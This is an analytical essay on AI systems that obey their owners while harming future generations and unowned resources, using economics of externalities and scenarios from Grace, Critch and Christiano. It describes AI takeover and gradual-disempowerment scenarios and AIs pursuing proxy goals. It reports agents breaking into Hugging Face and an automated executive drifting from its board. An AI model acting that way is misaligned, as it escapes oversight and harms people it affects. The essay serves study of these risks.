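# Catastrophe from AI that serves its owners at the expense of future people and unowned resources

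## How an obedient AI can cause a disaster

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can help cause a disaster while doing exactly what its owner wants, if the owner's plan harms people who have no say in it. Suppose a mining company buys planning software that finds the cheapest way to empty a deposit. The company gets what it paid for, but the people who will live next to the waste heaps in eighty years had no part in the purchase, and making the software follow the company's wishes more closely would not help them. Research on the dangers of AI mostly concerns a different problem, systems that do something their owners never wanted.

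AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Welfare economics has studied the costs that decision-makers impose on others, such as pollution, since Arthur Pigou's work of 1920. Korinek and Balwit (2022) combine the two fields in *Aligned with Whom?*. They call a system directly aligned if its goals agree with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on others, and socially aligned if its goals agree with those of society, counting everyone the system affects. A system can be perfectly aligned with its operator and still be badly misaligned with society.

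### The terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation an AI system acts for, such as a bank that uses software to rank its loan applicants. The word comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not do it properly.

A *faithful AI* does what its principal wants, as the principal would have described it beforehand. For example, if a bank wants applicants ranked by how likely they are to repay, a faithful AI ranks them that way. The nearest term in the alignment literature is "intent-aligned". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the usual definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers only the AI's motive. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if he honestly thought the person wanted apples,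 and so is one who misses a bad side effect because he knows too little about the world. A faithful AI must also succeed in doing what its principal wants, which rules out such honest mistakes.

*Misalignment* is a gap between what a system does or aims at and what its principal wants. In an example from Korinek and Balwit, Ted, a developer, builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data, but the program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are still biased.

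Some writers use "misaligned" more broadly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, counts a system as misaligned if it serves one group of principals at the expense of others, and he includes people the system merely affects among its principals. This makes much of the harm to future people misalignment by definition, which rules out asking whether more obedient systems would prevent it, a question the narrow sense leaves open. The practical disagreement is small, because LaCroix also concludes that the solution depends more on governance than on engineering.

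An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone who took no part in it, such as factory smoke dirtying a neighbour's washing. To *internalise* it is to make the decision-maker bear the cost, which need not eliminate the harm. Korinek and Balwit point out that a company that improves its product hurts its rivals, and most societies willingly allow this.

An *unowned commons* is a resource, such as the atmosphere, that many can use up and no one owns. An *absent party* is an affected person who cannot bargain, buy, vote or sue, especially someone not yet born, such as a child in the 2090s whose town has been lost to the sea. From here on, *catastrophe* means harm on the scale of a society or of humanity that is hard or impossible to reverse. The permanent failure of the rains that feed a subcontinent would be a catastrophe, but a poisoned river, though a grave harm,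 would not.

### Telling disobedience from faithful service

To determine whether an AI caused a disaster by disobeying its principal or by obeying, investigators can establish what the principal wanted before the outcome was known, then ask whether the harm would still have occurred if the AI had done exactly that. If it would not have, misalignment caused the harm. Otherwise, the cause was what the principal wanted, or the rules that left the principal free to pursue it.

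If Ted's program had done what he wanted, it would not have discriminated. Korinek and Balwit contrast him with Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, finds out that it sharply increases political polarisation, and does not change course. The model does what Mark built it to do, and one that did it better might well polarise people more.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) explains why it matters to establish what the user wanted before the outcome is known. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed. Someone who chooses among these after the damage is done can describe almost any harm as unintended. "Misalignment" then means whatever went wrong, and no evidence could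 show that a harmful system was aligned. Großmann points to the law of negligence as a comparison, since courts are supposed to judge conduct by what was knowable at the time. He gives the example of an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system did well by the wishes and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later contributed to severe social harm, a judge who looked only at consequences would still have to declare the system misaligned.

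Judging whether an AI is misaligned by its consequences also requires a cutoff date, and Großmann notes that the broader notion of misalignment does not provide one. If the harm falls on people not yet born, everyone who made the decision could die before the harm can be assessed.

A faithful model that causes harm is easy to mistake for a failure of direct alignment. In a variant of the same story, Korinek and Balwit have Mark learn of the polarisation and feel dismayed, and they now present the case as such a failure because he gave the model too narrow a goal. The model and its effect are the same, and only Mark's reaction differs. But any owner of a ruinous system can profess dismay after the damage is done. A better test is what Mark would have said the day before launch if somebody had told him that the model would hold people's attention and set them against each other. If he would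 have launched it anyway, the model was faithful to him, however bad he felt later.

Some principals would have had no settled answer if asked about the side effect, because they had never considered it, and their response would have depended on how the question was worded. Korinek and Balwit write that delegation can first go wrong when principals work out their own goals, before they convey those goals to the system and before the system turns them into actions. An owner's past conduct, such as whether they stopped the last time someone warned them of something similar, helps a little, but the test cannot decide every case.

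Whether a system is faithful to its owner also depends on how much the owner cares about other people. Most owners care somewhat, though less than they care about themselves, and a faithful system gives other people's interests the same relative weight. If an owner would gladly have given up a tenth of his profit to spare a coastline, a system that floods it without ever showing him that option has failed him. If he would have refused the trade, the same system is faithful.

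OpenAI's agents were disobedient by this test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Agents that had kept to their task would not have broken in, and Großmann reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the intrusion a "misalignment incident".

A perfectly faithful AI is an idealisation, and developers do not aim to build one. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on steering AI models while they run, reproduces guidance for Anthropic's model Claude. Under this guidance, when users' wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. So a current commercial model may refuse some requests that a perfectly faithful one would carry out. It is less clear how far this protects future people, because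 a contractor can only follow codes that someone has written, and few are written to protect people living eighty years from now.

### Why absent parties cannot bargain

A living neighbour can act when harmed, so the harm is often put right without any change to the machine that caused it. In the best-known account of how this happens, *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued against the view that an externality always calls for a tax on whoever causes it. His central example, retold in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2020), is a rancher whose cattle eat a neighbour's crops.

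Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher $50 but eat $80 worth of the farmer's corn. If the law makes her pay for the damage, she won't buy the steer. If it doesn't, she still won't buy it, because the farmer can offer her $60 not to, which leaves them both better off.

To state the argument generally, let *h* be the number of cattle, φ₁(*h*) the rancher's gain and φ₂(*h*) the value of the farm to the farmer, which falls as *h* rises. With no agreement between them, the rancher adds cattle until another steer brings her nothing, at a herd size *h**. They do best together at a smaller herd, *h*°, where the gain from one more steer equals the loss in crops. Suppose the farmer has a right to unharmed crops and sells her permission to graze. The most he can charge is her whole gain, φ₁(*h*) − φ₁(0), so he chooses the herd size that maximises φ₂(*h*) + φ₁(*h*) − φ₁(0). If the rancher instead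 has the right to graze, he must compensate her for what she loses by keeping fewer cattle, so he maximises φ₂(*h*) + φ₁(*h*) − φ₁(*h**). The two expressions differ only by a constant, so both are largest at *h*°.

This result, the Coase theorem, depends on demanding conditions. Medema (2020) states it for rational parties who can bargain at no cost. The parties also have to be well informed, it must be clear who holds which right, and a court must be ready to enforce the deal. Deryugina and colleagues cite a proof that an efficient result is no longer guaranteed when there are several people on either side, because they have to coordinate among themselves. Coase doubted that the conditions often hold. Still, people do strike such bargains, and most of the substantial environmental ones that Deryugina and colleagues found involved more than two parties.

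If the farmer is replaced by a person born in 2090, her losses are as real as his and φ₂ is still in the sum, but nobody can make the rancher an offer on her behalf, so the herd stays at *h**. Granting her a right to be free of harm would not by itself fix this, because nobody could sell the rancher permission to keep even one steer. Strict enforcement would therefore rule out the whole herd, and no enforcement would return it to *h**, so neither would produce *h*°. In a textbook case from Saylor Academy's *Market Failures and Government Policy*, fishermen and plantation owners negotiate over a pesticide, starting from what each side gets if the talks fail. People not yet born cannot negotiate, so they are left with the no-deal outcome. As Gregory Howard writes in *The Value and Applicability of Coasian Bargaining in an Intergenerational Setting* (2011), "The future cannot sit opposite the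 present at any negotiating table." Howard would appoint a living person to negotiate for them, a remedy that belongs with the laws discussed later.

It is hard even to say what a fair bargain with future people would have been. A large change in energy policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different policies lead to different people being born. *Efficiency and Future Generations* (Broome, 2018) shows that common notions of economic efficiency fail when the populations being compared differ in size or in who exists. Broome has to construct a new notion before he can ask what internalising greenhouse gas emissions would achieve.

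Markets protect some future interests through ownership. The owner of a forest who expects to sell it in thirty years has a reason not to strip it now, because doing so would lower the sale price. Nobody can sell the atmosphere, so nobody gains by preserving it for a buyer. This is why harm to future people and harm to unowned resources so often occur together. *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations* (Wolf, 1996) argues that markets cannot properly protect the needs of future people, and rejects two of the most promising replies.

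A court needs a plaintiff whose right has been infringed. *Climate Change and Intergenerational Justice* (2008), a law article, reports the view of some theorists, often libertarians, that people who do not yet exist cannot have anything, including rights. It seems correct to reply that they will have rights once they are born, and that present conduct can violate those rights in advance. Even so, no plaintiff exists while the harm is under way. Once one does, she has to identify who caused the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability for AI agents can work only if someone can trace the harm to an actor, which requires a record of who decided what. Few companies keep such a record for eighty years, and many will not last that long.

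As for elections, Buchanan writes in a law review article that American politicians on each side of virtually every policy debate invoke children and grandchildren, often as shorthand for all future generations. That is some evidence that voters care about future generations. It also suggests that the appeal does little to settle these debates, since both sides make it and people who haven't been born can't dispute what either side says.

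### When an externality becomes a catastrophe

Most externalities, including those that fall on absent parties, are small and stay small. An externality becomes a catastrophe through some combination of scale, accumulation and irreversibility.

AI's most direct effect is on scale. Many institutions were built when doing a thing a thousand times took a thousand times the work, and they still depend on that. Großmann gives the example of public comments, applications and legal filings, which AI can produce in large enough numbers to overwhelm the offices that receive them. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that limits on watching everyone would have been redundant when surveillance took so much labor and money. Finding ways to profit at the expense of future people also takes a lot of work, and people will find more of them with a tool that makes the search easier.

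*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates the harm from an AI agent by multiplying the probability of failure by the exposure, the agent's authority to act and the extent to which its actions spread, then adding up the results for every party the agent affects. If "failure" means departing from the owner's wishes, an obedient agent scores zero, however much everyone else loses. The formula covers obedient agents only if "failure" also includes doing what the owner wants in a way that injures outsiders.

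When harm accumulates slowly, it can stay hidden until the people responsible have died. Imagine farms that pump 98 units of groundwater a year, which they can do indefinitely because rain adds 100. Then each farm installs irrigation software that finds a use for 5 per cent more water, and the total rises to 102.9. If the ground holds 290 units in reserve, the wells run dry after a hundred years. Every farmer got what he asked for, and nobody lost much in any single year. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air in a similar way, as each year's emissions add to those left from earlier years. Real systems may also have thresholds, and Großmann stresses that a small further change beyond one can have a very large effect.

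Irreversibility matters more for absent parties than for anyone else, because most of them eventually arrive. A child born in the 2090s will one day be able to vote, sue and bargain, and she can then have reversible harm undone, though late and at some expense. She can't do this if the harm is permanent. Permanent harm is catastrophic when it destroys something a whole society depends on, such as its water or climate. Losing an orchid species to a new quarry is also permanent, but society carries on.

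## A business owner and his strategy AI

In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace imagines a business owner, Bob, deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. Buying it would change his life, because his business will thrive with it and he will struggle without it. He also suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably buys it without hesitating, much as businesses run petrol vehicles even when the people involved sincerely expect climate change to be a massive catastrophe in hundreds of years.

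Bob's suspicion is right. The systems make money for many companies and gather resources and influence over time. Their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. They eventually put every resource in the universe into many thriving twenty-first-century businesses, which leaves the future worthless.

Grace does not explain where the systems got such an odd goal. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes one way a system could acquire one. Developers often train a system by rewarding good results, and the system may learn to pursue something that only accompanied good results during training. In one of Carlsmith's examples, every maze a system trains on has a green arrow at the exit, so the system learns to look for green arrows instead of exits. A strategy AI trained on company accounts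 might likewise learn to pursue healthy-looking accounts.

According to Grace, the disaster required both Bob and the AI. Bob had to prefer a good business to a long and glorious human future, and the AI had to have values of its own that made that future worthless. The technology created an option that suited them both but was worse for everyone else: Bob got a great business and the AI got the future. Grace says legislators or the technology's makers may have left the decision to Bob by accident, which is one reason she doubts that the usual categories of AI disaster fit the case.

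So Grace's AI is not fully faithful, because it gathers resources for a purpose Bob never gave it. Bob would have bought it even if he had known exactly how things would end, which might seem to make it faithful by the test applied earlier to Mark's recommendation model. The cases differ because polarisation was a side effect of Mark's model doing its job. An employer may knowingly hire a brilliant salesman who pads his expenses, because the sales are worth it. The salesman is still dishonest, even though the employer has accepted padding he never wanted.

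The AI in the story may never break a law or fight anyone for control. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* considers a similar case, in which cooperative and law-abiding AIs end up in charge. It counts this as a takeover, and a bad one if the AIs' alien goals leave the future with very little value.

### If the AI wants only what Bob wants

Suppose instead that the AI has no goals except Bob's. Bob runs a chain of cold-storage warehouses, and the AI finds him a cheap coolant that no law restricts. The gas leaks, stays in the air for centuries and does most of its damage to the climate about 300 years from now. The AI tells Bob all of this, he says to go ahead, and the business thrives.

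The worst part of Grace's ending is now gone, because the AI has no reason to hoard resources for itself. What it earns goes to Bob and later to whoever inherits the firm. A reader replied to Grace's essay that aligned systems would ultimately yield their resources to their owners, and that the future would not be worthless even if every human had such a system. That seems right about who controls the future, but it does not help with the coolant gas, which will still be in the air however many warehouses Bob's heirs own.

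Another reader replied that solving alignment would make Bob more likely to buy the AI, because it would really be trying to help his business. In Grace's version, Bob has at least one selfish reason to hesitate, since an AI with its own goals might turn against him while he is alive. An aligned AI would remove that worry, so better alignment could lead to more buyers and more schemes like the coolant one.

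The variant also changes which remedies would work. If a disaster needs both an indifferent owner and an AI with its own values, fixing either one prevents it, as a further reply to Grace pointed out. In the coolant case, the developers have already fixed the AI and the damage still happens, so preventing it requires changing what Bob wants or what he is allowed to do.

Some measures against an AI's own ambitions would not help future people and might make things worse for them. Carlsmith discusses building systems with only short-term goals, which would have less reason to gather power because they would have less time to use it. He doubts this would be enough, partly because companies have long-term goals and will want AI to pursue them. If Bob did buy a system whose only goal was next year's profits, it would have little reason to take over the world, but it also wouldn't have any reason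 to look for a coolant that is harmless in 300 years.

The coolant case depends on fewer assumptions than the basic argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Grace (2022) lists holes she sees in that argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The argument begins with the claim that such systems are likely to be goal-directed. Someone who rejects that claim can still accept the coolant case, because a good search program with no goals could have found the gas. *Alignment is not all you need* similarly describes big challenges that would remain even if researchers solved alignment perfectly, starting with coordination.

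### What the damage costs Bob

Grace gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a million owners like Bob buy the AI, each does the same amount of harm, and together they will cost people 300 years from now $1 trillion. Carlsmith uses the same sum as an example of high-impact damage from AI systems that seek power.

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future cost counts for less today. At 3 per cent, a cost of $103 next year counts as $100 now. Over 300 years the sum is

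$1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1.03³⁰⁰ ≈ $141,000,000

because 1.03 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 7,100. Bob's share is a millionth of that, or about $141. If the AI raises his profits by more than $141, he would buy it even if somebody sent him the bill today.

The owner's share of the damage would be $1 million without discounting, and discounting reduces it to $141. But the damage will occur long after his death and nobody will charge him for it, so it costs him nothing if he cares only about himself.

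Bob's share falls from about $50,500 at a discount rate of 1 per cent to 44 cents at 5 per cent. A common defence of discounting is that money can grow. If each of the million owners paid $141 into a fund that earned 3 per cent a year above inflation, it would hold about $1 trillion after 300 years, enough to compensate everyone harmed. But Bob and the others set up no such fund, and it would have to survive for three centuries. The people harmed would also need to be able to buy what they had lost, which would be impossible in Grace's ending because the AI systems hold every resource in the universe.

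A trillion dollars is far too low an estimate of the loss in that ending. Suppose the loss were $100 trillion a year, somewhat less than the world economy now produces, and that it began in 300 years and never stopped. Discounted at 3 per cent, Bob's share would be about $470,000, which might well stop him if he had to pay it. If the loss is really that large, he goes ahead mainly because he never has to pay, not because of discounting.

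### Would a real owner behave like Bob?

Carlsmith similarly argues that deploying a risky AI system can be rational for the person deploying it but very bad in expectation for society. He compares this to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. He is writing about systems that might seek power against their owners' wishes, but his reasoning applies equally to a system that does what its owner wants and has harmful side effects. His agreement with Grace is not fully independent, since she thanks him for the conversation that led to her essay.

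He also sees an important difference from climate change. Emissions usually do the emitter little harm, and only after a delay, while someone who releases a dangerous AI could be among its victims, perhaps immediately. This gives owners a selfish reason to be careful, though a weaker one if each system adds only a little to the total risk. Bob is closer to the emitter, because he expects the trouble in several hundred years and so has almost no selfish reason to be careful.

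Bob is probably less selfish than the calculation assumes. Most people care about their children and grandchildren, and he may care about descendants he will never meet. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts thirty years, he will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. Suppose ten billion people then share the $1 trillion loss equally, at $100 each. His descendants lose about $102,000 between them, but Bob's own purchase causes only a millionth of that loss, about ten cents between them. Even if he cared about them as much as himself and didn't discount their losses, he would still buy the AI unless he also cared about the rest of the ten billion people.

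He might also vote to ban the AI. A ban would save his descendants $102,000, and his competitors would have to manage without the AI too. One reply to Grace suggested that Bob might prefer a contract forbidding such systems if he knew that everyone else would sign it. That seems right, and it means that his purchases are poor evidence of the future he wants. His support for a ban may be weak, though, because $102,000 in 300 years is worth only about $14 today when discounted at 3 per cent a year, and few people would campaign for that amount.

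If Bob expects to sell the business when he retires, he has the same reason to look ahead as the forest owner who expects to sell. That reason is fairly strong over a few decades but weak over centuries. At a 3 per cent discount rate, $1 million of damage to the firm in thirty years lowers its value today by about $412,000, while the same damage in 300 years lowers it by $141. The sale price also reflects only damage to the firm, not what the coolant does to the air.

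Competition does not always lead to disaster. Carlsmith points to pharmaceutical companies, which compete hard to be first without safety having collapsed, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have kept standards high enough. He concludes that how much competition endangers safety is an empirical question in each industry. Injured patients can sue and other patients can stop buying the drug, but future people can do neither, so their protection has to come mostly from regulation.

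Bob may also have misjudged what his purchase does. Another objection in the reply that proposed a contract is that he never gets to choose between a good business and a good future, because other people will buy the AI even if he refuses. On this view, AI takes over either way, and he only chooses whether his business does well or fails. If so, Grace's remark that Bob liked the outcome more than a long human future is too harsh, and persuading one Bob to be more public-spirited might only make his business fail.

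How much this excuses him depends on how the harm builds up. If each leak of coolant adds a little warming, Bob's refusal prevents his share, unless a rival expands and leaks the same amount in his place. If the harm instead arrives all at once when the number of buyers passes some threshold, most purchases make no difference and one causes the entire loss. If Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of being the buyer who pushes the number past the threshold, his purchase does an expected $141 of harm in today's money, the same as before. He can ignore the harm only if he has good reason to think the threshold is far away, or that others will cross it whatever he does.

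His purchase could also do more than an average share of the harm. An early customer helps the supplier stay in business and improve its product, and his success may push his competitors to buy. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes this pressure at every level of society, with those who hand more control to AI winning at the expense of those who don't. Carlsmith illustrates it with an imaginary species of chimpanzee, cleverer than people, that can design vaccines and devise business strategies. He expects that some people would use the chimps despite knowing the risks, and that those who refused would fall behind. Bob may face the same pressure, because some of his competitors may already have bought the AI by the time he decides.

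## An economy of obedient automated firms

Once all of Bob's competitors have bought the strategy AI, Bob's decision matters little. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines where that could lead in a story he calls the production web. He wanted it to show how AI could wipe out humanity without any single person, company or machine being the cause.

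### The production web

The story begins when several technology companies sell management software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that don't adopt it become less competitive, so the pressure to automate keeps growing.

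The most automated firms close deals fastest, which makes them attractive partners for each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other and with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually the group can survive without buying anything from outside. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

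People then lose track of what the firms are doing. Banks run by humans are too slow, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether their firm is serving people or just keeping them content. Lawsuits fail because competition law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers get plenty of goods at very low prices.

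By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and people can no longer survive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), had already given a reason to take this last step seriously. People need water, complex food and a narrow range of temperature and air pressure, while machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, so an economy of machines could change the planet a great deal before the machines had any trouble.

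Critch retells the story with different details, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever participants carry out the steps. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process heading towards the same result. Critch therefore doubts that fixing or shutting down particular AI systems would be enough, and he would also try to reduce the competitive pressure.

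He returned to the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies the dangers of AI by who is responsible for them. The main change is that each firm, which roughly maximised production in the 2021 version, now pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating human business leaders. The new ending is also less final, because people still have a chance to stop the firms by force, though even if they succeed they face decades of hardship and possibly famine. Critch and Russell compare these people to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and end up guarding the trees.

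### Are these firms obedient?

In the comments under the 2021 post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the software in the story was not doing what its users wanted, so this looked like ordinary misalignment. Critch asked how she knew. If she was inferring it from the bad ending, she was making the mistake Großmann warns about, judging a system's aims by what happened later. Critch offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made any particular decision in the story.

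Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment appeared earlier, took up the offer. He argued that an aligned firm would automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as any other firm, but would still be earning for its shareholders. He asked at what point it would use its resources against their interests. If food and oxygen were running short, the shareholders would want both, and an aligned firm should work as hard to secure them as to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also explain to the board what was coming.

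Christiano also doubted that competition forces firms to neglect people. Competition makes them produce and invest, but it does not determine what their owners do with the proceeds. Suppose the average owner saves 99 per cent of her income and another owner, who wants to live well, saves 95 per cent. Christiano estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, but that she would still have about 5,000 times as much as when she started.

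Critch replied with a story in which an automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct its understanding of what they want. The meetings slow the firm down and its competitors pull ahead, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer of them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. The firm then moves away from what its board wants, even though the executive has followed its instructions at every step. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch suggests that antitrust law may be one obstacle.

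Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and argues that small shortfalls can compound. He gives the example of 0.9999, which is close to 1 but falls almost to zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

Christiano was not persuaded. He said an executive who keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment, as is one who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check on him every day. He still saw no explanation of why the shareholders fare so badly.

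I<!-- -->t seems to me that Christiano is right about the story as Critch wrote it.

 

Whether an AI is faithful to a firm's owners depends on what the board would have said about its plan beforehand. Directors who agreed to fewer meetings accepted some extra mistakes, but they would never have agreed to a plan that left their own shareholders without air. An AI that carries out such a plan is not faithful, however many instructions it followed along the way. Critch partly conceded this. He would have called the firms "imperfectly aligned" but accepted "misaligned", and he agreed with a reader that the story would be implausible if either alignment or coordination were much better. The 2023 version has the same difficulty, since a firm that has inherited some executive's taste for size and status is of little use to shareholders.

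A narrower version of Critch's argument still holds. Even if each firm does what is best for its owners given what the other firms are doing, all the owners can end up worse off than if the firms had cooperated. Christiano accepted that aligned systems do not automatically bargain well, though he expected them to bargain about as well as people do, or better.

Another commenter thought governments would step in. If the leading powers had honest AI advisers, they would learn that uncontrolled competition was going to kill everyone, leaders included. He thought those powers were few enough to make a deal and strong enough to enforce it. He compared their motive to the wish to avoid nuclear war, not to the altruism that an ideal climate policy would need. Critch was less confident, and put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more.

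The commenter's argument works only if the leaders expect to live to see the disaster. If it is two hundred years away, they have as little selfish reason to act as Bob had, even if their advisers are honest.

### When the loss falls on someone else

Suppose the firms are faithful to their shareholders, and are using up deep groundwater that will run out only after the shareholders and their children have died. The boards learn this from their software and go ahead, as Bob did with the coolant. The answer to Christiano's question is that the firms never use their resources against their shareholders' interests. The shareholders receive their dividends and have enough water, but the wells will be dry for people born later.

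Critch cites Grace's essay about Bob as an example of aligned AI that people use short-sightedly. The coolant variant fits that description better than Grace's original story, in which the AI has its own goals.

The outcome depends heavily on who bears the loss. Suppose 100 firms can each adopt a new automated process that earns the firm 10 and causes a loss of 30.

If the loss falls evenly on the 100 firms, each adoption reduces every firm's payoff by 0.3, including the adopter's. A firm therefore gains 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 by adopting, whatever the others do, so a faithful AI advises every owner to adopt. If all of them adopt, each firm gains 10 and loses 100 × 0.3 = 30, for a net loss of 20. A binding agreement not to adopt would have left each firm at 0.

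The agreement would not need to include every firm. If 34 firms hold back while the other 66 go ahead, each of the 34 gives up 10 and avoids a loss of 34 × 0.3 = 10.2. Getting them to sign is still hard, because each firm does better if the others sign without it. But they all have a reason to look for a deal, and AI systems that are good at negotiating could help them find one.

If the loss falls instead on people who have not been born, each firm gains 10 and loses nothing. Together the firms gain 1,000, and future people lose 3,000. Each firm would lose 10 by agreeing to hold back and would get nothing in return. Living victims could offer the firms 2,000 to stop, which would leave both sides better off, but the unborn cannot offer anything.

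| If all 100 firms adopt | Loss falls on the firms | Loss falls on absent parties |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm | −20 | +10 |
| All firms together | −2,000 | +1,000 |
| Absent parties | 0 | −3,000 |
| Everyone | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Would an agreement not to adopt help the firms? | Yes | No |

Everyone together loses 2,000 either way. If one owner bought all 100 firms, they would no longer compete. She would refuse the new process if the loss fell on the firms, because she would bear all the damage herself. If the loss fell on absent parties, she would adopt the process everywhere, just as the separate owners did. Competition therefore causes the disaster only when the loss falls on the firms.

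This limits what Critch's preferred remedies can do for future people. He wants more research on how firms and their AI systems can bargain and cooperate. That would help when the owners are among the victims, but otherwise better cooperation could make things worse, for instance by helping the firms share the cost of a deeper well or lobby against a limit on pumping. Christiano similarly argued in the thread that better cooperation makes many future problems arrive sooner, since human activity causes most of them.

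Most real harms fall partly on the living and partly on people not yet born. If a fraction *s* of the loss falls on the firms, each ends up with 10 − 30*s* when all adopt, which is negative only if *s* is more than a third. If half the loss falls on the firms, each loses 5, so they have a reason to agree to stop, which happens to protect the absent parties too. If only a fifth falls on the firms, each gains 4, so they have no reason to stop, and the absent parties lose 2,400.

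Christiano's argument about savings does offer some hope for future people, because it suggests that an owner can afford to protect them. Suppose a filter costs a firm 1 and prevents a loss of 30 to future people. An owner will buy it if he counts their losses at more than a thirtieth of his own. Without the filter, he would have to give up the firm's entire gain of 10 to prevent the loss, and he would do that only if he counted their losses at more than a third of his own. Few people may care about the distant future that much, but many probably care enough to buy the filter. An owner who doesn't care at all wouldn't ask his AI to look for one. A faithful AI with a mildly public-spirited owner would look, though whether it finds one depends on the technology.

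### One system becomes many

The production web scenario assumes that many firms will get the same powerful software. Critch and Krueger defend this assumption with a general argument. They say most safety research has dealt with one person or institution delegating to one AI system. Under their "multiplicity thesis," this arrangement would not last long, because soon after somebody learns to delegate effectively to a powerful system, other people will probably have incentives to acquire a share of it or build their own.

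They describe several ways this could happen. Outsiders will want some control over anything so influential. The system's creators may quarrel over how to use it, especially if they never discussed this because they didn't expect the system to work. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that see what the system can do will try to reproduce it.

On the optimistic reading, people will manage the many resulting systems much as they have managed other technologies, through treaties and shared rules. Critch and Krueger's examples are the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the technical standards of the internet, which a community with no formal hierarchy developed by rough consensus. The internet example is weak evidence that such agreements would protect parties who have no say in them, because everyone who adopted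 the standards gained by being able to connect with everyone else.

On the pessimistic reading, people will fail to coordinate unless researchers prepare the technical tools beforehand. Critch and Krueger point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted in a way nobody had planned. According to *TASRA*, the programs wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes, though people reversed the damage. Critch and Krueger also ask what would happen if, ten years from now, half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. The result might be wonderful, but if polluting industries sped up the most, they could quickly wreck the environment.

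The speed at which an economy uses up a resource affects who bears the loss. If automated firms drain a century's supply of water in ten years, many of the owners will still be alive when it runs out. More of the loss then falls on them, which gives them a reason to agree on a limit but much less time to negotiate one. Future people and unowned resources are in most danger when the economy grows fast enough to do permanent damage but slowly enough that the owners don't live to see it.

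Critch and Krueger do not predict which reading will prove correct. They recommend preparing for the pessimistic one because a warning is most useful when people act on it and the predicted harm does not happen.

### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from firms to culture and government. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over society without any hostile machines or sudden leap in AI's abilities. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies instead of on its citizens' wages has less reason to represent those citizens. It could also use AI to shape what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. In a conference version, *Position* (2025), they describe how such changes could reinforce each other, with economic power influencing culture and politics, and cultural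 change then affecting how people behave as consumers and citizens. They think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

A co-author argued in an online discussion that obedient AI would not prevent this. Organisations, more than individuals, develop and use AI. If the AI serves those organisations faithfully, people are safe only to the extent that the organisations serve people, which he thinks they do much less than they appear to. A commenter on Critch's post had made a similar point about companies. A woman may own shares in a firm that raises its share price by poisoning her town. An AI that faithfully maximises the share price would then make her richer while damaging her health.

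Future people have no influence of their own, so they depend on living people who have some, such as a voter who worries about her grandchildren or an official who enforces a limit on pumping. If these people lose their influence, future people lose their only protection.

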